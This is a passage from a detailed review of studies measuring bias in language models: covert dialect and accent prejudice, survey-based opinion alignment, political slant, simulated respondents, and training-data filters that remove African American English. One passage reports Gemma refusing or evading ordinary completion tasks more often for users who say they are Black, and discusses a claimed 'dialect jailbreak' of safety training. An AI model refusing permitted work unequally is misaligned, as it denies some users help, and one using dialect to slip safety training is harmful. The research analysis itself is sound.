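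A model may favour "life" over "death" whatever the defendant wrote, so Hofmann and colleagues adjusted for the probability of each outcome when the prompt contained no tweet. A "death" decision therefore means that the tweet raised the probability of "death" relative to "life". The model might still have answered "life" if asked for a verdict. The difference between the dialects is meaningful, but 27.7% is not an estimate of how often a model would sentence an AAE speaker to death.

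The experiments also don't predict what a court or an employer's software would do. Hofmann and colleagues deliberately left out all other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. In a real trial or job application, witness statements or qualifications might outweigh that effect, or it might decide close cases. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, a product already in use, but did not test how it judges people. To test real hiring decisions, researchers would need to send matched applications through a working hiring system and compare who reaches the shortlist.

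### Larger models and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had stronger covert stereotypes than smaller ones, even though they were better at predicting AAE text and less negative when a prompt named a race.

To study the effect of training on human feedback, they compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for overt associations. It rose from −1.15 to −1.03 for covert ones, but that change could be due to chance.

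The gap between overt and covert associations therefore widened, but only because the overt ones improved. The paper's discussion also describes covert prejudice as stronger in models trained with human feedback, but its own test doesn't establish that. The strength of the covert stereotypes went from 0.153 to 0.187, with a p-value of 0.3. The test used nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a moderate change in either direction, and it compared only one pair of models. Even so, checking for bias only by asking a model about named groups can mislead developers. GPT-3.5 would have looked much better than GPT-3 on such a check, even though its responses to AAE showed no clear improvement.

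### Comparing two writers side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed the models one text at a time, but an employer choosing between applicants may have a model compare them side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements with the same Twitter pairs and three models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, laziness and politeness.

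They measured the gap by dividing the average difference between the paired ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. This effect size, called Cohen's d, counts as small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. When rating tweets separately, the models favoured SAE on nearly every trait. The effect was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation in all three models, but below 0.2 for determination.

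Side-by-side comparison made most gaps larger. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by an average of 52%. In these comparisons, its average ratings for intelligence were 2.89 for SAE tweets and 2.30 for AAE tweets, and for laziness they were 2.12 and 3.02. The evidence from Llama is weaker because the model refused to rate about 40% of the tweets shown separately but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of results partly cover different tweets.

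Kondapally and colleagues asked the models to rate the content of a tweet, not its writer, so informal writing could also affect the scores. In one of their examples, a model gave the AAE tweet 5 for incoherence and the SAE version 2, but gave both 3 for intelligence. The AAE tweet leaves out "is", which is AAE grammar. It also lacks full stops and spells "night night" as "nite nite", which has nothing to do with AAE and might make the tweet harder to follow. High incoherence scores are therefore weak evidence of prejudice against people. The differences in intelligence and laziness scores are better evidence, although they come from the same pairs of tweets, which differ in more than dialect.

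Anyone who copies this design should run each pair in both orders. The printed prompt for comparisons with dialect labels puts the SAE tweet first, and a tendency to favour the first text would add to the gap.

### Naming the dialect or the group

Kondapally and colleagues also tested prompts that labeled each tweet's dialect. The labels increased the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini when the models compared tweets side by side, but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the models rated tweets separately. So the abstract's statement that bias "only worsens" with labels is too broad.

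Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found more favourable associations when prompts named a group. But Hofmann and colleagues named races ("Black" and "white"), while Kondapally and colleagues named dialects ("AAVE" and "SAE"). Both results could be correct, because developers may have trained models to speak well of Black people without addressing how the models describe a dialect.

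Results from German support that reading. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and reproduced the bias when making decisions. Telling the model that someone spoke a German dialect produced more bias than showing it text in the dialect. Valentin Hofmann, the lead author of the 2024 study, co-wrote the paper.

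A test can also vary the identity that the user claims. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user claimed no identity, and only the dialect of the instruction changed, from SAE to AAE or Singaporean English. The test measures how a model treats the user rather than which traits it assigns to them, but it separates the effect of a stated identity from that of a dialect.

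Qwen never refused. Gemma was about 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. Most of these refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than outright refusals. Gemma evaded 630 of the sentences for the user who claimed to be Black and 116 when the instruction was in AAE.

The missing identity statement explains this drop better than the dialect does. With a plain SAE instruction and no stated identity, Gemma evaded only 95 sentences, slightly fewer than with AAE. Haq and Saldías call the drop a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. However, dialect itself seems to have reduced evasions only for Singaporean English, which had 16. The AAE instruction was also a single line that the researchers wrote with help from a language model, so it may not represent how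 AAE speakers write.

### Training a model to give equal ratings

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the gap with extra training, known as fine-tuning. They took the scores Llama-3.1-8B had given SAE tweets when rating them separately, then trained it to give the AAE versions the same scores. They hoped it would learn to ignore the difference in dialect.

When the fine-tuned model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it shrank for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but grew for the other eight. Training on separate ratings therefore did not reliably reduce bias in side-by-side comparisons, where it had been larger.

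The paper is unclear about which traits improved. Its introduction lists intelligence, articulation and sophistication among the traits for which bias fell, but in the results section the gaps for all three grew when the model rated tweets separately. Fine-tuning also sharply reduced Llama's refusals, to about 5% of AAE prompts and 3% of SAE prompts. The ratings before and after training therefore cover different sets of tweets, and this difference alone could change the size of the gap.

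A simpler remedy was to instruct the model not to let dialect influence its ratings. This reduced many of the gaps, sometimes by more than fine-tuning did, but the effect varied with the wording and between runs. Neither remedy is reliable enough for an employer to assume that a corrected model will rank applicants fairly. Kondapally and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may remain prejudiced even when its scores are equal, because training it to produce matching scores need not change the associations behind them.

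### Race or prestige?

A model could judge AAE more harshly because of racial stereotypes, the dialect's low prestige, or both, and comparing AAE only with SAE can't separate these causes. The German results suggest that a model can be prejudiced against a dialect without race being involved. Bui and colleagues trace prejudice against dialects such as Bavarian to their association with rural people and peasants.

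Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University addressed this problem in a paper that won an award at the 2026 AIES conference on AI and ethics. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they created 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how strongly ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, associated the writers with words such as "reliable" and "shady", producing more than half a million scores.

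The prompts presented the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate to test whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that they chose housing partly because telephone experiments had already documented discrimination by landlords. Companies are also proposing AI tools for rental platforms.

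Including two Nigerian varieties helps separate the effect of prestige from that of racial stereotypes. Both varieties suggest a Nigerian writer, but Nigerian Standard English has more prestige than Pidgin. If low prestige caused the harsh judgements, Pidgin should be judged more harshly than Nigerian Standard English, and if racial stereotypes caused them, both should be judged more harshly than SAE. Dalhousie News reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. This shows that dialect matters, but it is not enough to establish which explanation is right.

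A low score for Nigerian Standard English would still be ambiguous, since it could reflect prejudice against foreigners or unfamiliarity with the dialect rather than racial prejudice. Adding a standard variety from a mostly white country, such as Ireland, would help separate the effect of race from these other explanations.

A model may judge a dialect harshly even when the dialect has local prestige. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 news texts in Nigerian English, which Nigeria's educated elite and national media use. GPT-4 rated them as less professional than versions in Standard English and described local features as errors or informalities. The experiment had only four pairs of texts, so it is weak evidence, but it justifies a larger experiment.

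### Judging people by their accents

Speech lets researchers compare accents while keeping the words the same. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, November 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of how AI models score people in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read the same script.

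Differences in swearing, spelling or formality of wording can't explain this result. A general preference for American accents can't fully explain it either, because British speakers also scored well. The tasks are also closer to real uses of AI than a murder trial with a tweet as evidence.

Recordings of different people reading the same script can still differ in pace, fluency and sound quality. Recording the same person in two accents, as in the original matched guise experiments, would remove many of the differences between speakers. The purpose of the score also matters, because a test of spoken English may reasonably consider pronunciation that listeners struggle to understand, while an interview score should depend mainly on what the applicant says.

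## Measuring whose opinions a model expresses

Matched pairs don't work for opinions, so testers compare what a model produces with what people think. They mainly give the model survey questions, have it write freely about politics, or ask it to answer as a member of a particular group. The same model can look balanced on one test and slanted on another.

### Survey questions

In 2023, researchers began using opinion polls on a large scale to measure whose opinions language models express. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) turned 15 Pew Research Center polls into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. Pew had recorded who gave each answer, so the researchers could calculate how 60 groups of Americans had responded, including Democrats, widowed people and people over 65.

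The researchers gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option's letter as the next token, rather than having the model pick an answer. They treated these probabilities as the model's distribution of opinion and compared them with the shares of people who chose each option.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved, multiplied by the number of steps it travels along the scale. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". A group's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a model's split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. To match them, 30% has to move three steps, from the first option to the last, which costs 0.9. Another 10% has to move one step, from the second option to the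 third, which costs 0.1. The distance is 1.0. With four options it can't exceed 3, so the score is:

1 − distance / (number of options − 1) = 1 − 1.0 / 3 ≈ 0.67

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a model's overall score for a group is its average over all the questions.

Even the least typical of the 60 groups matched the US public better than any of the nine models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback were often further away. The table gives scores for two OpenAI models: davinci, which was only pre-trained, and text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback.

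| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The ranking of income groups fits this description, since text-davinci-003 matched richer people better than poorer ones, while davinci did the opposite. But text-davinci-003 also matched both liberals and rich people less closely than davinci did. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, probably because training on human feedback favours majority answers. For example, it expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, which no real group of liberals would.

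Some groups had low scores with every model, including people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The pattern also varied by topic. The two newest OpenAI models were closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion, so a single label such as "left-leaning" describes them poorly.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and morality. They tested one model from Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions the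 model was much more one-sided than people were. When the choice was between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Durmus and colleagues measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same score as one that always answers "not at all". On a four-option question, the OpinionQA method, which uses the Wasserstein distance, would give the first model 0.67 and the second 0. The Wasserstein distance is therefore better for scales, while the Jensen–Shannon distance suits questions whose options have no natural order.

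The models in both studies are now old, but the gap between countries persists in newer ones. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used the OpinionQA score to compare models up to GPT-5 with people in 66 countries on 144 World Values Survey questions. They had each model write out a percentage for every answer option instead of reading its internal probabilities. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Although a Chinese company developed DeepSeek-R1, its answers were not especially close to those of people in China.

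Chile's high score is less impressive than it looks, because a country whose people answer much like the rest of the world will get a fairly high score from almost any model. Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country, and this average matched Chile better than DeepSeek-R1 did. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the world average did. It matched several developed countries better than the average did, and most other countries worse.

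### What a survey score can hide

A model can get a respectable score without ever expressing a minority's opinion. Suppose 60% of a group answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that always answers yes is 0.4 away from the group, so it scores 0.6.

A model that answered yes and no equally often would score 0.9 on the same question without any information about the group. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calculated a similar baseline for 59 four-option Pew questions about economics. When every option was given a probability of 25%, the average distance from people's real answers was 0.582, equivalent to an OpinionQA score of about 0.81. All eight scores in the table above are lower than that, although they come from a larger and more varied set of questions. Davinci may therefore score higher than text-davinci-003 partly because its answers are more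 spread out, and not only because it has learned more about what Americans think. Testers should report the score for equal probabilities next to the model's own, along with how often the model concentrates its probability on one option.

The results can also depend on how the question is formatted. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. So a model could appear closer to one country's opinions than another's only because of the order of the options.

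Khan and colleagues also re-examined another team's claim that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. That team had made the model choose between two countries. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences when they offered four answers, none of them neutral. When they added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. This is good evidence that the ranking depended on the forced choice, but a model that answers a direct question neutrally can still favour some countries when it writes or makes decisions.

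These experiments make single survey results hard to trust, but they don't overturn all the earlier work. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with reordered options and different prompts, and their main results held. Khan and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so a small change in probabilities could change the answer. An average over many questions and formats should be steadier. A sensible test would vary the format and report a difference between groups only if it is larger than those caused by formatting.

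A model's measured opinions also depend on how its answers are drawn. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and measured the average squared difference between their answers and people's. When Mistral explained its reasoning first and Libovický averaged many randomly varied runs, its difference from Americans was 0.022, within the range for pairs of Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). With the same prompt but only the most likely output, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the largest gap between any two countries in the study (0.069, between Germany and Iran).

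A model can match a population's answers to each question separately and still miss the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of answers occurs. Suppose half of a population supports higher taxes and half supports stricter policing, but hardly anyone supports both. A model could match both halves exactly while producing simulated respondents who support both or neither.

Libovický tested this by having each model answer the whole questionnaire in one conversation and treating each run as a respondent. The Mistral setting that came close to Americans on single answers matched the correlations between their answers much less closely. The distance between its pattern of correlations and theirs was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between real countries. Mistral's answers were too strongly correlated, as if every respondent followed a fixed set of principles.

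Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a similar problem when they tried to make Phi-3-mini, another small model, answer like ten demographic groups. They compared prompting the model to speak for a group with using versions that other researchers had trained on posts from Reddit forums for those groups. On single questions, the Reddit versions came closer than prompting to people's answers for eight of the ten groups. But the correlations between their answers to different questions barely resembled the real ones, with a similarity of 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Prompting did slightly better, at 0.16. Two random halves of the real respondents reached 0.999, so noise in the survey can't explain the low scores.

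Both studies used only small models, and larger ones may reproduce the links better. Until someone tests larger models this way, a good match on single questions is weak evidence that a model can represent a group's outlook.

### Political slant in open-ended answers

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to explain an issue, draft a speech or help them choose a candidate than to complete a Pew survey. Three projects in 2026 examined this kind of output. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports a test by The Washington Post. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues collected 148,302 texts from six models before the Swedish election in September for *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). Princeton researchers audited ChatGPT just before the US midterm elections and published preliminary results in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*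 (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026).

| | US policy questions (The Washington Post) | Swedish proposals | Users' own accounts (Princeton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | More than two dozen questions | 107 proposals, 77 writing tasks and 3 wordings | Questions about candidates, the government, voting and election news |
| **Access** | Direct access to the models, with no user history | Direct access to the models, with no user history | 160 people's ChatGPT accounts, with memory on and off |
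| **Length** | Up to 30 words | Up to 1,024 tokens | No stated limit |
| **Scoring** | A reporter looked for left- and right-leaning arguments | A model judged support for the proposal | Two models rated slant towards Democrats or Republicans |

In Schaul's test, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments, and only one answer was purely right-leaning. For example, the model favoured higher taxes on the wealthy and abolishing the electoral college. DeepSeek's model was almost as one-sided. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more purely left-leaning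 ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as conservative, made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

The Swedish results look very different. OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral or mixed texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but Bruinsma and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in how far each model was from the different parties. Chalmers University of Technology's press statement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), places most of the models near the centre of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception and wrote more conservative texts on migration, crime and gender.

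Researchers at Princeton found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations moved its answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. On a scale from −3 to 3, the difference between a personalised answer and an impersonal one was about 0.1 points larger than the difference between two impersonal answers. Both effects are small. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, so most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

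Answer length probably explains some of the disagreement between the US and Swedish tests. A model with 30 words to answer a question about health insurance has little room for a second argument, and Anthropic told Schaul that Claude usually has more space for context. But Gemini included both sides within the same limit, and a lack of space doesn't explain why the one-sided answers were nearly always on the left.

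The Swedish test also used a different standard. Schaul sorted arguments by the American left and right, while Bruinsma and colleagues compared texts with eight Swedish parties. Support for tax-funded health care counts as left-leaning in the United States but is ordinary in Sweden, so the same text could look slanted in one test and moderate in the other. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest this too, noting that a similar US study found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

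The conclusion that the models are in the Swedish political centre has a further weakness. Bruinsma and colleagues placed models and parties on a scale from −2 (complete opposition) to 2 (complete support), but the parties could only be at −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be at 0 on every proposal, so its average distance from each party would be between 1 and 2, depending only on how often the party had chosen "completely". All the distances in the study are between 1.45 and 1.92. A party may therefore appear close to a model because the party answered the questionnaire cautiously, even if the two share few positions.

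The wording of the requests also encouraged agreement. One supposedly neutral request asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already assumes a side. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals under this wording. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender (0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), although these proposals have conflicting aims. The models seem to have been following the request more than expressing a position.

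Grok's results are more convincing because a habit of agreeing can't explain both its opposition to the third legal gender (−0.46) and its strong support for repeal (1.92). Grok also supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (1.22), while the other five models averaged −0.03. These results are compatible with Schaul's finding that Grok leans left on American questions, because a model can be well to the right of other models and still make more left-leaning than right-leaning arguments.

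Unlike the other two, the Princeton figures measure how much ChatGPT's answers change when it can use information about a person. This audit would show no personalised slant if ChatGPT gave everyone the same left-leaning answer, while a test without user history would miss slants that differ from user to user. Both kinds of test are necessary, and an auditor shouldn't use a good result on one to dismiss a bad result on the other.

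Each project also has limitations. Schaul's test used few questions, though the newspaper ran each one five times and found the balance of arguments relatively stable. OpenAI, which has a content partnership with the newspaper, said it couldn't reproduce the results. Bruinsma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify every text and had not finished checking its classifications against those of human readers. The Princeton researchers warn that their figures may change, and their participants came from only five states.

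### Complaints from the right, the left and outside the West

Conservatives, including President Donald Trump, complain that chatbots are biased against them. Schaul's results support this complaint for the short answers from OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models. Both models argued against the death penalty, for instance, which most Americans have supported for decades. The Swedish results support the complaint less, and Gemini's answers show that a major company's model can present both sides most of the time.

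Many on the left worry about political pressure in the other direction. Trump signed an executive order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and some Democrats fear that companies will respond by tilting their models to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that such pressure would undermine trust. Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Grok's texts on Swedish migration and gender policy give the worry some basis, but there is little sign so far of a general move to the right.

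A related complaint is that presenting both sides can make an extreme position look respectable. Gemini was the only model in Schaul's test that offered an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. Some scholars also argue that a middle position favours whichever side is already stronger. However, when researchers from Dartmouth and Stanford asked 10,000 Americans to judge older models' answers, respondents preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views.

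People outside the West can object that this argument is about American politics. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that the data behind AI models tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The low scores for Egypt and Myanmar support Budak's point. An answer that gives Democrats and Republicans equal space may still leave out opinions that are common in Cairo, and a test that counts only left- and right-leaning arguments would not detect that.

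The World Values Survey, used as evidence for this complaint, grew out of a European project, so its questions may miss what matters most to people elsewhere. A national average also hides disagreement within a country, so a model that matched Egypt's majority perfectly could still leave out the views of Egyptian minorities. Measurement can't settle whether a model should match the distribution of opinion in any population.

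### Asking a model to speak for a group

Researchers and companies sometimes survey models instead of people, asking how a Republican or a Russian would answer a question. If the answers were accurate, this would be a cheap way to learn the views of groups that surveys seldom reach. It also tests what a model can express when asked for a particular viewpoint.

In 2023, models did poorly when asked to express a particular group's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues asked models to speak for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, tried three kinds of prompt, and counted whichever worked best on each question. Most models improved a little, but they still matched some groups better than others. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave a conservative stereotype that didn't reflect how divided Russians were. It assigned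 a probability of 74% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians chose, the same share as among Americans. It assigned 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose.

A model that picks one typical answer for each group can exaggerate the differences between groups or erase them. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a gap of 20 points. If the model always gives each party's majority answer, support becomes 100% and 0%, and the gap grows to 100 points. If real support is 80% and 60%, support becomes 100% in both parties and the gap disappears. In both cases, the model's answers hide the disagreement within each party.

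Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that studies of simulated respondents disagree partly because they set models two different tasks. In emulation, the model plays one person at a time and researchers add up the answers. In estimation, the model estimates what percentage of a group would choose each option. They tested three pairs of models on both tasks. Each pair had a base model, which had only pre-training, and a version trained further to act as an assistant. The groups included Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes.

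The base models were better at emulation. Groups that were further apart in the survey also tended to be further apart in the models' answers, with a correlation between 0.61 and 0.75, but the models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The assistant versions matched the pattern less closely, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.59, and about doubled the differences. Their replies were also much more repetitive, which fits the tendency to give one typical answer per group. These distance figures measure how far apart two groups are, so on their own they can't show whether a model got the direction of each difference right.

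The assistant versions gave better estimates on average in the two larger pairs, but neither version of the smallest model was consistently ahead. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, did best. On average, about 14% of the respondents in its estimates would have had to change their answers to match the real survey, compared with 27% for a guess that gave every option equal probability. The survey dates from 2019, so its published results may have been in the models' training data, and a new survey would be a harder test.

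Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that strong models estimate opinions well. When an English prompt told GPT-5 to answer as someone from a given country, its score rose from 0.835 to 0.895 for China and from 0.883 to 0.913 for Germany. These results are compatible with the stereotype of Russians that Durmus and colleagues found, because Durmus and colleagues tested an older model and read the probabilities of its answers, whereas Liu and colleagues had models write out percentages.

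The two teams disagree about language. Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the model closer to people who speak those languages. Liu and colleagues found that using a country's language helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons, and they call it more effective than existing methods. That claim is too strong for their results for China and Germany. On average across the models, changing the language alone helped about as much as naming the country in English. For GPT-5, naming the country helped considerably more. The local language was most useful when added to other methods. The newer models, the professional translations of the survey and the written percentages could all have contributed to Liu and colleagues' more positive result.

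Khan and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that people from another country are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model is. They asked five models to answer as people from 15 countries. Even with an optimised prompt, the models' answers were almost twice as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. But GlobalOpinionQA contains only the share of each country choosing each answer, not individual questionnaires, so the study presumably compared single answers from the models with national averages. A real person's answers would also be far from the national average, so the comparison may make the models look worse than they are.

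In Williams and colleagues' experiment, telling Phi-3-mini which group to represent made its answers less varied than people's. Versions trained on a group's own Reddit posts gave more varied answers, which often exaggerated how much the group's members disagree. These versions also did worse for older people and people from the Middle East, perhaps because few members of those groups post on the forums that supplied the training text.

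A model can also contain information about group differences without using it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined Mistral-7B's internal activity as it processed descriptions of 169 combined identities, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. In some parts of the model, identities with similar real survey answers produced similar activity, with a correlation of about 0.6 for combinations of age and party. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their average error.

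This conflicts with Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that base models preserve about 70% of group differences. Different groups may partly explain the conflict, since Grief-Albert's team included strong political identities such as "very liberal", while many of Robbani's groups combined race with religion or education with income. Grief-Albert's team also had newer models speak freely as if in an interview, which may give an identity more influence than a single multiple-choice answer. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same models and groups.

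Robbani also predicted survey answers directly from one part of Mistral's internal activity. These predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own, but they almost never put the groups in the right order on a particular question. The internal pattern was weakest for combinations of race and religion. Those groups are often small and have few respondents in an ordinary survey, which gives researchers more reason to simulate them but also makes the simulations harder to check.

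## Finding the stage of training at which a dialect is disadvantaged

When a model works worse in African American English (AAE), or judges people who write in it more harshly, developers need to know which part of training to change. The cause could be the training text, the way it is split into tokens, pre-training or the reward model. Researchers have looked for differences between dialects at each of these stages. Most of their tests are observational. They measure existing datasets and models without changing how the models are trained, so they can find a difference between dialects at one stage but can't show that this stage causes the gap in the finished model.

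### Filters that remove dialect text

Google built C4, the collection of web pages behind its T5 models, partly by deleting every page that contained a word on a blocklist. The list was originally compiled to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this step. It estimated each document's dialect with a classifier built from 60 million tweets and census data on the places the tweets came from. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English, 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English.

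Much of the removed text was harmless. Only 31% of a sample of removed documents fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and other groups concerned medicine, science or law. The blocklist also deletes a page containing a listed word regardless of who wrote it, although Dodge and colleagues point out that a slur Black speakers have reclaimed is less offensive when one of them uses it.

To filter GPT-3's web text, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell random web pages from books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit, and favoured pages that resembled the second group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, got higher scores. Each effect was small. Where local home values were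 twice as high, for instance, a school's average score was one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained about 14% of the differences in scores between schools.

These results concern places, so they are only indirect evidence about dialect. But the filter also scored opinion pieces about five points lower when they used words like "I" or "you". AAE features are most common in casual conversation, where people use those words often, so a filter like this would probably remove a lot of AAE even if grammar had no effect on the score. The filter did not select for accuracy either, since articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones.

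In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues to look for AAE in 12 large collections of training text. Its share ranged from 0.007% of documents in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, whose creators filtered it relatively lightly. In FineWeb-Edu, a baseline collection that keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

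Many of the documents behind these figures are not AAE. Three AAE speakers who had studied linguistics read 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found AAE features in fewer than half at every level of classifier confidence, and the lowest share, 23%, was among texts to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9. Many of the other texts in that group were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier must also have missed some AAE, because it was trained on tweets and most web pages are not like tweets, but this check can't measure how much.

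The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-made, and others came from companies using AAE-like slang in their marketing. About 12% of the AAE documents shared eight-token sequences with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this material learns much of its AAE from adverts and songs, which might help explain the exaggerated features in the imitation interviews that Dunlap and McCoy collected.

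Deas and colleagues then ran 16 automatic filters on web text, and 13 of them gave AAE lower scores than SAE. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment counted a text as AAE if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 fewer than a third of such texts had any AAE features. Some of the texts that scored low may have been lists of search terms, which a quality filter is supposed to remove. The 42% figure for the blocklist has a similar weakness. However, the blocklist very probably did remove real AAE, because it made every feature measured by a separate AAE grammar detector rarer, including the missing "is".

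Filters are probably not the main reason AAE is so scarce. Deas and colleagues found that AAE made up about 0.11% of documents in C4 without the blocklist and 0.08% with it. This comparison leaves out the effect of filters that ran before the blocklist, but they also suspect that the choice of sources matters more than filtering. Most of the 16 filters gave transcripts of everyday AAE speech better scores than AAE tweets or song lyrics, and hardly any such transcripts are online.

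### The extra tokens

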